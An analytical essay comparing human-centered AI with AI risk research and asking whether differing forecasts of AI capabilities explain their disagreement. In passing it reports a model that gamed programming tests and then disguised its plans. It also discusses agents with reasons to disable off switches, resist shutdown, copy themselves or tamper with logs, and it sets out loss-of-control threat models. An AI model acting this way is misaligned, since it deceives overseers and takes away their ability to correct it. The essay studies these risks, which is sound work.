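# Human-centered AI and AI risk research: how far different expectations about AI capabilities explain their disagreement

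## The two research fields and the claim about why they disagree

Human-centered AI is a research and design movement to build artificial intelligence (AI) that strengthens human abilities and keeps people in control. AI risk research is the study of how advanced AI could cause large-scale or irreversible harm, including by escaping human control, and how to prevent it. Researchers in both fields want safe systems. Those in human-centered AI tend to work on interfaces, explanations and how to divide work between a person and a system, while those in AI risk tend to work on testing models for dangerous abilities and making systems behave as intended when nobody can check every step. One explanation for this difference is that the two groups expect future AI to have different capabilities.

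### What each field studies

Human-centered AI is a field between AI and human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, compares the field's rise with the personal-computer boom of the 1980s, when engineers built machines mainly for experts and human-centered design arose in response. Shneiderman (2022), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, describes the goal as "supertools" that amplify what people can do. His framework allows high automation and high human control at once. The literature review *AI Assistance for UX* (2024) lists three concerns: making AI serve human needs better, finding design methods for safe and trustworthy systems, and safeguarding individuals, communities and societies.

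Human-centered AI research usually understands failure as harm to particular people. Xu lists biased output, opaque reasoning, over-reliance on the machine, the slow loss of human skills, and a weakening of meaningful human control. The cases Xu cites include self-driving cars that killed pedestrians and face-recognition errors that led to wrongful arrests. A system can be accurate on average and still fail by this standard if the people who rely on it lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. A typical research question, from the table of open problems in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (Xu, 2025), is how to model collaboration between people and AI, including the trust and awareness they share, while people keep the leading role.

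AI risk research starts from general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides the technical side of the field into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring systems and intervening after release. The paper followed a conference in Singapore in April 2025 with more than 100 participants. It leaves out policy research, which the wider field includes.

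Loss of control is the failure that most sets this field apart. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define it as one or more general-purpose systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They think it would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. The propensity could come from misalignment, in which a system's goals conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. Smaller failures matter to these researchers partly as early signs. Song and colleagues describe a system that found ways to pass programming tests without solving the problems. When its developer trained it to stop planning such tricks, it learned to disguise the plans. A typical research question from the same document is how reliably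 a less capable AI system can oversee a more capable one.

"Loss of control" thus appears on both lists, with different meanings. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. Human-centered researchers mostly mean something like the passive kind. The two fields also overlap. On the AI risk side, Song and colleagues include field studies of AI's effects on work, privacy and mental health in their research program. On the human-centered side, *HCI for AGI* (Morris, 2025) proposes a program for human–computer interaction that starts from progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks.

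### The claim

The claim under test is that the two fields recommend different work mainly because they expect different systems.

On this account, each field's program makes sense given its forecast of AI capabilities, and the two fields really disagree about the forecast. Suppose AI remains a bounded tool, with a limited range of functions, that acts only within a use its designers and users understand. A competent person can then inspect what it produces and overrule it, and the best way to make AI safer is to help that person do so, with clearer displays, better explanations, training and audits. Now suppose AI becomes a general agent, which pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions with little or no human direction at each step, and that it does most intellectual work better than its supervisors. A supervisor who cannot follow the work cannot meaningfully approve it,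 and an override button is of little use if nobody can tell when to press it or if the system can get around it. Safety then has to come from the system's own goals, or from checks that do not depend on one person's understanding.

Some statements from the two fields are consistent with the claim that different expectations about AI capabilities explain their disagreement. Xu writes that in the foreseeable future AI alone will be unable to handle many complex or unfamiliar situations, so people will have to stay involved. Bengio and colleagues trace disagreement about loss of control to disagreements about future capabilities, behavioural propensities and deployment. This is limited support, because capabilities are only one of the three factors and Bengio and colleagues do not rank them.

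### Five assumptions inside a forecast

A "capability trajectory" is the expected change over time in what AI systems can do, how widely and independently they can do it, and how well they do it compared with people. It combines at least five assumptions, and two people can agree on some of them but not others.

- Generality, the range of different tasks that one system can do. A developer can test a narrow system on most of what it will meet. Nobody can list everything a general one might do.
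- Independence of action: does the system wait for instructions, or act as an agent?
- Level relative to humans. What matters here is whether people will remain good enough at the work to check it. At the far end lies superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
- Timing. Two researchers may expect the same system, one in five years and the other in a hundred, and reasonably choose different work today.
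- Whether designers know the settings of use in advance. User testing presupposes a user and a task that someone can study beforehand, and a general-purpose model may end up in settings its developers never considered.

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to separate some of these. It rates systems on performance (depth) and generality (breadth). Performance has five grades above "no AI". An "emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, a "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th, and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each grade has a narrow and a general version, and a general system earns a grade only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. The paper rated AlphaFold, which predicts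 the three-dimensional shape of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT, as it was in September 2023, as general but only emerging. The ratings of general systems are long out of date, but a system can still be far ahead on one axis and far behind on the other.

Autonomy gets a separate scale, which describes how people and the system divide the work.

| Level of autonomy | Who does what | Example given in 2023 | Some new risks at this level |
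|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | People do everything | Sketching with a pencil | None beyond existing ones |
| 1. Tool | A person fully controls the task and automates routine parts | Grammar checker | Loss of skills; disruption of established industries |
| 2. Consultant | AI has a substantive role, but only when a person calls on it | Summarizing documents with a language model | Over-trust; targeted manipulation |
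| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program | Attachment to AI as if to a person; rapid social change |
| 4. Expert | AI drives the work; a person guides it or does sub-tasks | Using AI to advance scientific discovery | Mass loss of jobs |
| 5. Agent | AI acts fully autonomously | Autonomous personal assistants (not yet possible in 2023) | Misalignment; concentration of power |

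The last column offers some support for the claim. Lost skills and over-trust, near the top, are standard topics in human-centered AI, while misalignment, at the bottom, is the central topic of AI risk research. The same group of authors identified different dangers when they looked at different systems, as we would expect the two fields to do if the claim is true.

But Morris and colleagues also stress that a model's capability does not determine how much autonomy it has. More capable models "unlock" higher levels of autonomy, but designers and users choose among those levels, so someone could develop an AGI and decline to let it act alone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likewise notes that the framework treats autonomy as a separate dimension of human–system interaction, not as a condition for a rating. This complicates the claim that different expectations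 about capabilities explain the disagreement, because a forecast that agents will be everywhere also depends on what companies and customers will do with the technology. Two people could agree about what the technology will be able to do and still disagree about how widely agents will be used.

The framework is coarse in places. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and proposes five values for generality. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that Morris and colleagues allow only two, narrow and general. Different scales also use the same term differently. In the table above, the "consultant" is the AI, but *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines its levels by the user's role, so its "consultant" is a person whom the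 agent asks for advice. Anyone comparing two forecasts of "AI as a consultant" needs to know which scale each forecaster had in mind.

Capabilities are also hard to measure. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the 2023 framework, finds that existing tests miss much of the breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. The scales also leave out timing. Morris and colleagues treat the interface, task, scenario and user as context that strongly affects risk but is not part of the rating. Two people could therefore put a future system in the same cell of the chart and still disagree about how dangerous it will be.

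### What would count for and against the claim

In effect, the claim is that capability forecasts are the main crux between the fields. A crux is a question that, if settled, would change at least one side's conclusion in a disagreement. The term is common on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, where Bensinger, Arnold and gjm call belief B a crux for belief A if changing one's mind about B would change one's mind a lot about A.

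"A lot" leaves room for degrees, and forecasters have put numbers on them. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), gives the example of a person who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%. (The institute counts human extinction and unrecoverable collapse as existential catastrophes.) This person thinks that some nearer event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate of catastrophe drops to 6.2%; if it does not, the estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 25%, as they must if the person is consistent:

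0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

Waiting to see whether the event happens is more informative when the two conditional estimates are further apart and when it is less certain whether the event will happen. The same question can be a strong crux for one person and not a crux at all for another.

If different capability forecasts are the main reason the two fields disagree, people who share a forecast should roughly agree about the risk and about what work is worth doing, whichever field they come from. People should also change their views when evidence about capabilities contradicts their expectations. For example, a human-centered AI researcher who had assumed that AI could not work unsupervised for long should give more weight to loss of control after seeing AI do so, while a risk researcher who saw progress stall should give it less.

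*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint essay in the magazine Asterisk, is a small example of the first pattern. Its writers are forecasters who think superintelligence may arrive within a decade and two scholars who expect AI to spread as gradually as electricity or the internet did. The scholars grant that if AI able to do virtually everything people can do, faster and cheaper, is developed and deployed within the next decade, its effects would not be normal at all, so a different forecast would change their conclusion. However, neither camp represents human-centered AI as a field, and the writers still disagree about how far other controls can make up for unsolved alignment.

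The claim would be weaker if people with the same forecast still disagreed, if new evidence about capabilities changed nobody's recommendations, or if the two fields already held similar forecasts. The position paper *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) is a possible counterexample. It expects superhuman AI, yet it recommends close collaboration between people and AI and relates its position to human-centered AI. One paper can show that this combination of views is possible, but not how common it is.

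Even if people's forecasts closely matched their recommendations, the forecasts might not explain the recommendations. A person who dislikes the idea of AI that replaces people may find predictions of such AI hard to believe for that reason. Checking whether the same people change their recommendations after new evidence is a better test than comparing opinions at a single moment.

### Rival explanations

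The fields may simply have different values, with one prioritizing harms that identifiable people suffer now and the other prioritizing the survival of humanity. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to emerging risks, dropping the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. They explain the change as a division of labor with other assessments, including that of a United Nations panel, so it is only weak evidence that the fields' values differ.

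Other rival explanations come from a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 22 domain experts and forecasters with strong track records who disagreed sharply about AI risk. Their disagreements show what can divide people over AI risk, but the institute did not recruit them to represent human-centered AI, so the findings only suggest what divides the two fields.

One rival explanation is that people disagree about whether AI will have dangerous goals of its own. This includes disagreement about instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal would give a capable system reason to seek resources and resist shutdown. Another explanation is that people differ in how much they trust institutions. Someone who expects companies and governments to notice danger and respond in time can accept a forecast of very powerful AI without much alarm.

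The last rival explanation is that people differ in how much they trust long theoretical arguments. In the institute's project, the more worried group gave weight to arguments with several steps of logic, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments are much use for predicting the future. The skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their minds, so this explanation overlaps with the claim about forecasts. Unlike that claim, though, it can account for someone who fully expects superintelligence but does not accept the chain of reasoning from there to catastrophe.

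## What human-centered AI texts assume about future systems

Different forecasts can explain the disagreement only if human-centered AI researchers have a forecast. Their texts contain one, but they rarely separate it from advice on design and claims about what sort of thing a computer is. Progress in AI can refute a forecast, but not a preference for visible controls or the view that only people have intentions.

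Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who has written about user control since the early 1980s, wrote many of these texts. Others, including Xu, build on his framework. His writings from 1997 to 2026 cover enough time for some of his predictions to have come true or failed, but his views alone are not a sample of the field.

### The debates of 1997

In early 1997 Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab at two conferences on user interfaces. He defended direct manipulation, his 1982 term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, act in small reversible steps and see each result immediately. Maes defended software agents, which she defined as software that knows a user's habits and interests, takes the initiative, keeps running while the user does something else, and adapts as the user's interests change. They later published excerpts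 as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

Maes argued that the Web was too large and changeable for anyone to lay out on a screen, and she predicted that most computer users would soon be untrained consumers with more and more to keep track of. She expected them to delegate, as people do when they have too much to do. In the written statements for the second debate, published as *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), she predicted that agents would give almost anyone the kind of support staff that only a privileged few then had.

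In his statement, Shneiderman doubted that software could easily work out what people intend. At the debate he showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders. Some unexpected lines on it turned out to represent groups the police had brought in together in drug busts. He found it hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern the eye picks up in a tenth of a second. These are claims about what software can do, so better software could prove them wrong.

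He argued most forcefully that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents leads people to hold the computer responsible for failures that programmers or operators cause. This argument does not assume that agents are weak. If anything, it applies more strongly to agents that work well enough for people to stop watching them.

Maes and Shneiderman disagreed only partly about what software would be able to do. Maes thought they disagreed because Shneiderman studied professionals with well-organized data, while she studied untrained people on an untidy, changing Web. She also thought it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing, so she chose uses in which a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, would do little harm. For some chores, she did not want the control that a better interface would give her. She said she would not repair her own car even if it had a perfect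 interface for the job.

By the end of the debate, their positions had moved closer. Maes said that users must be able to understand an agent and take control when they want to, and Shneiderman replied that he could have written her slide himself. He conceded that adaptive software could be useful out of sight, like the controls inside a car engine, as long as the visible part stays predictable. UIST, a conference on interface software, scheduled a new debate between them for November 4, 2026. Its announcement, *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents* (2026), declares no winner. Direct manipulation remained the basis of touchscreens and creative tools, while Maes's agents arrived under other names, such as recommender systems and AI copilots.

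### Two dimensions instead of one

In 1997 Shneiderman already favored more automation, as long as users kept their sense of control. In a 2020 paper he developed this view into the framework that most of the later human-centered work cited here starts from.

The paper argues against Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale, which has ten levels from full human control to full automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. Each step up takes some control from the person. The Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels for self-driving cars work the same way.

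Shneiderman uses two axes, one for automation and one for human control, so that a design can score high on both. One of his examples is equipment that gives pain medication to hospital patients:

- With low automation and low control, a drip bag delivers a fixed amount.
- With high automation and low control, a machine chooses the dose from the time of day and body sensors, although the sensors cannot tell how much pain the patient feels.
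- With low automation and high control, the patient squeezes a trigger for more, and a lock prevents doses that come too close together.
- With high automation and high control, the patient still squeezes the trigger, but software fits the dose to the patient and the disease, prevents overdoses and explains the limits. A hospital control center watches over hundreds of the devices.

He prefers the last design, though not for every task. Airbags and pacemakers have to act faster than a person can, so he accepts high automation with little human control there, after extensive testing. People who play the piano or bake want high human control with little automation. He also considers both excessive automation and excessive human control dangerous. His example of excessive automation is a flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX. Its designers believed that it could not fail, so they left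 it out of the user manual, and the pilots had no training in switching to manual override.

"Control" means something different in this framework than on the 1978 scale. On that scale, people have control when they make or approve each decision. In Shneiderman's examples, they have control when they can say what they want, see whether they are getting it, and step in. Elevator passengers, for example, choose the floor but not which car comes. Under this definition, control and automation can both be high. This works for elevators because a floor is easy to specify and to recognize on arrival. Shneiderman adds that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy. Until they have them, placing a system on the chart is a matter of judgment.

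The framework depends on how well people understand the task, not on AI staying weak. Shneiderman allows the computer more control over predictable tasks, and he expects more tasks to become predictable as their settings are standardized, as elevator shafts were. For complex, poorly understood tasks in varying settings, he wants both high human control and high automation. Most tasks given to general-purpose agents are of this second kind.

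### Expectations in the essays of 2020 and 2021

Shneiderman's 2020 paper *Design Lessons From AI's Two Grand Goals* separates two aims of AI research, emulating human abilities and building useful applications. He remarks that emulation may take 100 or 1,000 years. This is a loose estimate, but even 100 years would put human-like machines beyond the working lives of today's designers. He also holds that designers must tune solutions to each context of use. This advice assumes contexts narrow enough to tune for, which general-purpose models often lack.

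The clearest forecast is in Shneiderman's 2021 essay *Human-Centered AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology. He thinks future technologies are more likely to be "supertools" and "active appliances" than teammates, partners or collaborators. He models them on surgical devices, remotely operated drones, and control rooms such as NASA's for the Mars rovers. The forecast has no date, and it is partly about labels, since a company can sell the same system as a tool or as a colleague. Evidence can still test the part about whether people go on choosing the steps in a task or leave that to the machine.

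In the same essay, Shneiderman denies that autonomous machines could ever surpass or replace people in any "meaningful notion" of intelligence, creativity or responsibility. It is hard to know what would count against this. If a meaningful notion of intelligence includes being answerable for one's actions, no test score could disprove the claim. But Shneiderman supports it with testable claims that learning algorithms still fail in novel situations because they lack common sense, and that they repeat the past, including its mistakes. His evidence was Google Flu Trends, which predicted outbreaks from search queries until people's searches changed, and a Tesla that hit a white truck because it could not distinguish the truck from the sky.

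Shneiderman still expects a lot from computers. On the page for his book, he promises "superhuman capabilities" for people who use supertools. In a 1998 Forbes interview, *Banks that chat and other irrelevancies* (Shook, 1998), he asked for tools that would make people 1,000 times smarter. He doubts that independent machines are a good way to get there. In a 2019 essay, introduced by the university's news site, Maryland Today, he compares the pursuit of autonomous intelligence to alchemy and suggests that it could fail in the same way. On the five assumptions that make up a capability trajectory, Shneiderman is optimistic about what people can do with AI. He is skeptical about machines acting independently, about their replacing human judgment, and about how soon they might match people.

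### "Just a tool"

In March 2026 Shneiderman gave a talk on supertools for search at CHIIR (2026), a conference on how people find information. In his abstract he called generative AI "startlingly impressive, but alarmingly flawed." Before the conference he wrote to Chirag Shah, a researcher who had criticized the phrase "human-AI collaboration" for hiding who is responsible for what. Shneiderman (2026) quotes the exchange in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, a message to the movement's mailing list. He told Shah that people have agency, goals, intentions and desires, while any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)." In his view, calling computers agents raises them to the level of people and causes many misconceptions.

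Shah agreed about what the machines are but thought that "just a tool" might understate the practical stakes. Shah wrote that AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what their users believe they know, weaken their motivation to learn, and shift credit in ways that blur who is accountable. In Shah's account, this happens because companies and others deploy the systems as if they had agency, although they have none. Shah conceded that "supertool" captured the point well.

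Neither researcher predicted anything about future capabilities, so their disagreement was not over a forecast. It also shows that calling a system a tool implies little about how it will behave. A system that copied itself to another computer to avoid being switched off would still be running, whether or not people considered it a tool without intentions. AI risk researchers need only predict that behavior, and a human-centered researcher could accept the prediction while keeping Shneiderman's view of what machines are.

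### Which statements progress could refute

| Statement | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech technology will never be widely used (1998) | Forecast | Wide use of speech technology |
| Emulating people may take 100 or 1,000 years (2020) | Forecast | Machines that match people at most tasks much sooner |
| Supertools are more likely than teammates (2021) | Forecast, partly about labels | Systems in common use that choose their own steps |
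| Learning algorithms fail in novel situations for lack of common sense (2021) | Claim about present systems, often read as a forecast | Reliable work on unfamiliar problems |
| Machines cannot exceed any meaningful notion of human intelligence (2021) | Part forecast, part claim about what machines are | Depends on what "meaningful" includes |
| Aim for high automation and high human control (2020) | Design recommendation | No capability result, though some systems might make it impossible to follow |
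| Any computing machine is just a tool (2026) | Claim about what machines are | No capability result |

The forecast about speech has already failed, so we can see how Shneiderman responded. In the interview with Shook, he offered to bet 1% of his net worth against 1% of Bill Gates's over the future of speech. He had also told the 1997 audience that attempts to let people type questions to computers in ordinary language had not succeeded. In the 2021 essay, he named voice interfaces as the one humanlike technology succeeding with consumers. By March 2026, he was proposing a new ChatGPT interface in which users would start with a request in ordinary language, with a panel beside it showing controls for goal, style, tone and format.

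So he kept the recommendation after giving up the forecast. That counts against the claim that different forecasts explain the disagreement, because a recommendation based mainly on the forecast should have changed when the forecast failed. But the evidence is modest, because it comes from one researcher and concerns speech, which is only a way of giving instructions. A machine that works well without instructions would challenge his program much more directly.

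Some of his other statements look like forecasts but are about what people need. He told Shook that we do not need a computer that can diagnose as well as the best physician, and building one would not prove him wrong. The 2020 framework paper does make a forecast, that cars that let passengers read or sleep may not be achievable within the next decade. The driverless taxis now in service are the obvious test of that forecast.

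### Worries about autonomy and catastrophic failure

Human-centered researchers call AI a tool, but they also think it can be dangerous. Shneiderman's 2020 paper cites the 737 MAX crashes and the Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War. In the 2021 essay, he writes that a vision of AI that starts from machine autonomy is dangerous for people, societies and the environment, and that no weapons system should be fully autonomous, even where the case for autonomy in defense is strong. He wants the equivalent of a flight recorder in every robot, reports of all failures and near misses, and independent oversight in each industry. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) applies his framework to trading algorithms that traders don't oversee. Such algorithms could destabilize a market before anyone could react, which would make the traders' authority meaningless.

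These failures differ from the ones that most concern AI risk researchers. In Shneiderman's cases, a machine meets conditions that its designers did not foresee, or acts when people cannot step in, but no machine hides its plans or resists correction. His remedies also assume that people can recover from a failure or learn from it to prevent the next one. He writes that managers with good logs can often repair the damage from sudden market crashes caused by trading algorithms, and flight recorders make aviation safer because investigators learn from one plane crash how to prevent another. He recognizes that life-critical systems can do irreversible harm, but he does not discuss a failure so large that nobody could learn from it, or a system that tampers with its own logs.

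Shneiderman's response to Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, suggests that the two fields may be closer than the tool language implies. In July 2026 Bengio received a medal for societal impact and gave the opening keynote at HCI International, a large human–computer interaction conference held in Montreal. Shneiderman introduced him and wrote an admiring account for HCI International's *Successful conclusion of HCII 2026* (2026). He reported Bengio's warning of imminent dangers from AI systems, the call for "safe-by-design" systems, and the finding that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities. Shneiderman wrote that Bengio's aims, which include preventing intolerable harm and sharing power and wealth, are worth fighting for, but that leaders who decide by profit will make them hard to achieve.

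Shneiderman wrote this about four months after telling Shah that any computing machine is just a tool, so he evidently sees no conflict between the two statements. He does not say in the account that he now expects superintelligence or loss of control, and his one doubt was about institutions. In an earlier essay for Scientific American, he had urged readers to heed dark outlooks on AI as well as hopeful ones. Maryland Today's *AI Needs Pragmatists and Blue-Sky Visionaries*, which introduced that essay, listed the dangers as political tyranny and threats to privacy.

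### A camera and an agent that works for a day

The phone camera is one of Shneiderman's best examples of high automation combined with high human control. The phone sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands and difficult light. The user previews the picture on the screen, moves or zooms until it looks right, and can adjust the brightness or crop it afterward. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, a user who knows how can tap the person to refocus.

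Automatic focus used to be harder to control. During one of the 1997 debates, Alan Wexelblat took pictures with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and almost all were useless because the camera had focused on a poster in the background. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining the camera. He thought Wexelblat might share the blame as the user, as might the manufacturer, whose design gave no proper feedback. A live preview on a phone gives that feedback.

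Suppose a shop owner asks a software agent one morning to find a cheaper packaging supplier, negotiate by email and place an order, then doesn't look at it again until the next day. The 2020 paper lists six design principles for keeping people in control, and both systems can be checked against them.

| Principle | Phone camera | Agent unattended for a day |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent ways to form, express and revise intent | Holds: frame, zoom, tap | Holds in the morning; later only if the owner comes back |
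| Continuous display of the objects and actions of interest | Holds: live preview | The display may exist, but nobody is looking at it |
| Rapid, incremental, reversible actions | Holds: delete the picture and take another | Holds for drafts; often fails for sent emails and payments |
| Feedback on each user action | Holds | Covers one instruction, and none of the many actions that follow |
| Progress indicators | Hardly needed | Can hold, if they are accurate |
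| Completion reports | Holds: the picture itself | Can hold, if the report is accurate |

The packaging agent is harder to control mainly because it can do more kinds of things, not because it runs for a long time. Kasbah, a marketplace that Maes's group built in the 1990s, let people create agents to sell second-hand books and CDs. In Maes's example, the agent had two months to sell a CD. Its owner told it to ask $12 at first, go no lower than $9, and hold out until near the end. The owner knew the worst possible sale in advance and could take responsibility for it. The shop owner cannot do the same, because a sentence in one of the packaging agent's emails might commit the shop to a contract that nobody had thought to forbid.

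The owner could restore some of the missing conditions by setting a spending limit, insisting on approving anything irreversible, or having the agent stop every hour for a check. Each measure makes the agent more like the camera, but the approvals and checks also bring back some of the work the owner wanted to avoid. An open-ended task like this one therefore retains part of the old trade-off between automation and control, which the camera avoids because checking a picture takes a second.

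Anyone can look at a photograph and see whether it is sharp. Checking the agent's work takes longer because the owner gets a description of the result, written by the agent itself, and has to compare it with the emails and the invoice. Shneiderman's flight recorder would help, as long as the agent cannot alter it and the owner can understand what it records. If the agent negotiates better than the owner, the owner may not recognize a bad bargain even with a full record.

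By Shneiderman's standards, the unattended agent has too much automation for its level of human control and should be redesigned. That advice would stay the same if agents became more capable. But it doesn't protect against an agent that a company has already released without enough human control, or one that can get around that control. Judging how much this matters requires a forecast of how common such agents will become.

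Some human-centered work already starts from agents with growing autonomy. Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that the way developers now build agents hinders human oversight, and that long use of AI weakens the skills overseers need. The shop owner, for example, would become a worse judge of suppliers with every order the agent handles. Passi asks developers to treat overseers' needs as equal in importance to the agent's capability, through workplace procedures that keep people in practice and designs that support critical judgment. The aim is still to keep people competent to step in, but Passi's starting point is much closer to what risk researchers expect than Shneiderman's 2021 forecast was.

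## Why risk researchers expect general systems that act on their own

An AI purchasing agent running unsupervised overnight can lose a shop some money. AI risk researchers worry about agents that are far more capable, have much wider access, and resist correction. Their argument has four main premises, and only the first is purely a forecast of AI capabilities.

- Capability: developers will be able to build systems that make plans and that beat the best people at work that brings power, such as science, strategy and persuasion.
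- Incentives: companies and governments will want these systems to act on their own, because checking each step with a person is slow and expensive.
- Goals: some systems will pursue something their designers did not intend, and most such goals will give them reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
- Response: people will fail to regain control in time. This depends partly on how capable the systems are and partly on institutions.

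Researchers who take advanced AI seriously have argued with one another about the last three premises since at least 2008. Capability forecasts would explain the divide well if people disagreed only about the first premise.

### Why many different goals could lead to seeking power

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with something else, as a traveler buys a ticket to get somewhere. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all goal-seeking systems would share a few instrumental goals: protecting their goals from modification, protecting themselves from harm, acquiring resources and using them efficiently. He allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their own goals.

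The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, split the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a system would not start to care about people just because it became smarter. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, lists the five that Bostrom named: self-preservation, keeping the same final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

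Suppose the shop owner tells an agent to keep packaging costs as low as possible for the next ten years. Costs will probably rise if the owner switches it off in the second year or gives it a different goal. A bigger budget and access to more accounts would give it more ways to cut costs. An agent that compares these outcomes will favor staying on, keeping its goal and gaining access, even if it has no fear of death or desire for power.

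In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell attributes the risk to the "standard model" of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. If people leave something important out of the objective, the result gets worse as the machine becomes more capable. In lecture slides, Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It cannot do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch.

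Russell's remedy is to give the machine the goal of satisfying human preferences, leave it uncertain what those preferences are, and have it treat human behavior as evidence of them. An example shows why this could help. Suppose a robot estimates a 60% chance that its owner wants some action, which would then be worth +10, and a 40% chance that the action is harmful, worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot leaves its off switch alone, and the owner knows whether the action is harmful and stops it only if it is, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so by its own estimates the robot does better with a working off switch.

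The advantage disappears if the robot is already certain what the owner wants or if the owner cannot tell good actions from bad ones. An owner who pressed the switch at random half the time would cut the expected value from 2 to 1, and the robot would do better to ignore the switch. So even this remedy works best while people can still judge the machine's work, an ability that human-centered AI also tries to preserve.

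Several philosophers doubt that instrumental convergence can support so much of the argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes strong and weak versions of the thesis. Even if power is useful for many goals, it does not follow that many agents will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad examines the leading defenses, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough for the argument. *The Veto Variable* quotes another philosopher, Gallow, who would not give better than even odds that an agent's choices will promote its own survival.

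Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but thinks it may predict little. Without knowing an agent's final goals, we often cannot say which of its options would give it more power. The thesis predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If Tarsney is right, the premise about goals depends partly on the forecast about capabilities, because the reasons for seeking power are clearest for the most capable systems.

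### Could AI simply remain a tool?

All of this reasoning applies to agents. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) asked why advanced AI had to be an agent. Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was reviewing a charity that wanted to give future superhuman AI "Friendly" goals. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings, and the program has no goal that tricking anyone would serve.

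Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by their instructions. Both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. A tool then shows a person the action, its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. In nearly all software of the time, programmers could keep the calculation and leave out the execution. Karnofsky thought AGI should be pictured as a tool by default. He complained that Omohundro had excluded tools by definition, since he counted a system as AI only if it has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world.

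Karnofsky was more pessimistic about agents than the charity he was criticizing. He thought that releasing an all-powerful agent with a "Friendly" goal would have more than a 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. This part of the dispute was about whether very intelligent systems would act independently, not about how intelligent they would become.

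Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012). He argued that a system that only gives advice sounds safe when described in English but much less safe once someone tries to write it as a program. A planner for hard problems cannot check every possible plan, so its answer depends on how it searches as well as on what the user asked. People may also be unable to check the answer. If the system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, for example, they may be unable to verify that the protein will fold as predicted.

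Designers could try to fix this by scoring answers on their effect on the user. But if the score depends on how good the final result is for the user, the search may favor false statements that lead to that result. If it depends on how happy the user ends up, the search may favor answers that persuade the user to take drugs. In both cases, a system that only displays text would be choosing the text for its effect on the reader, which would remove the distinction between advising and acting.

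Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's account of ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without human approval. We notice the programs that make suggestions because those are the ones we deal with. In most other cases, getting human advice would take too much time or effort, or add too little.

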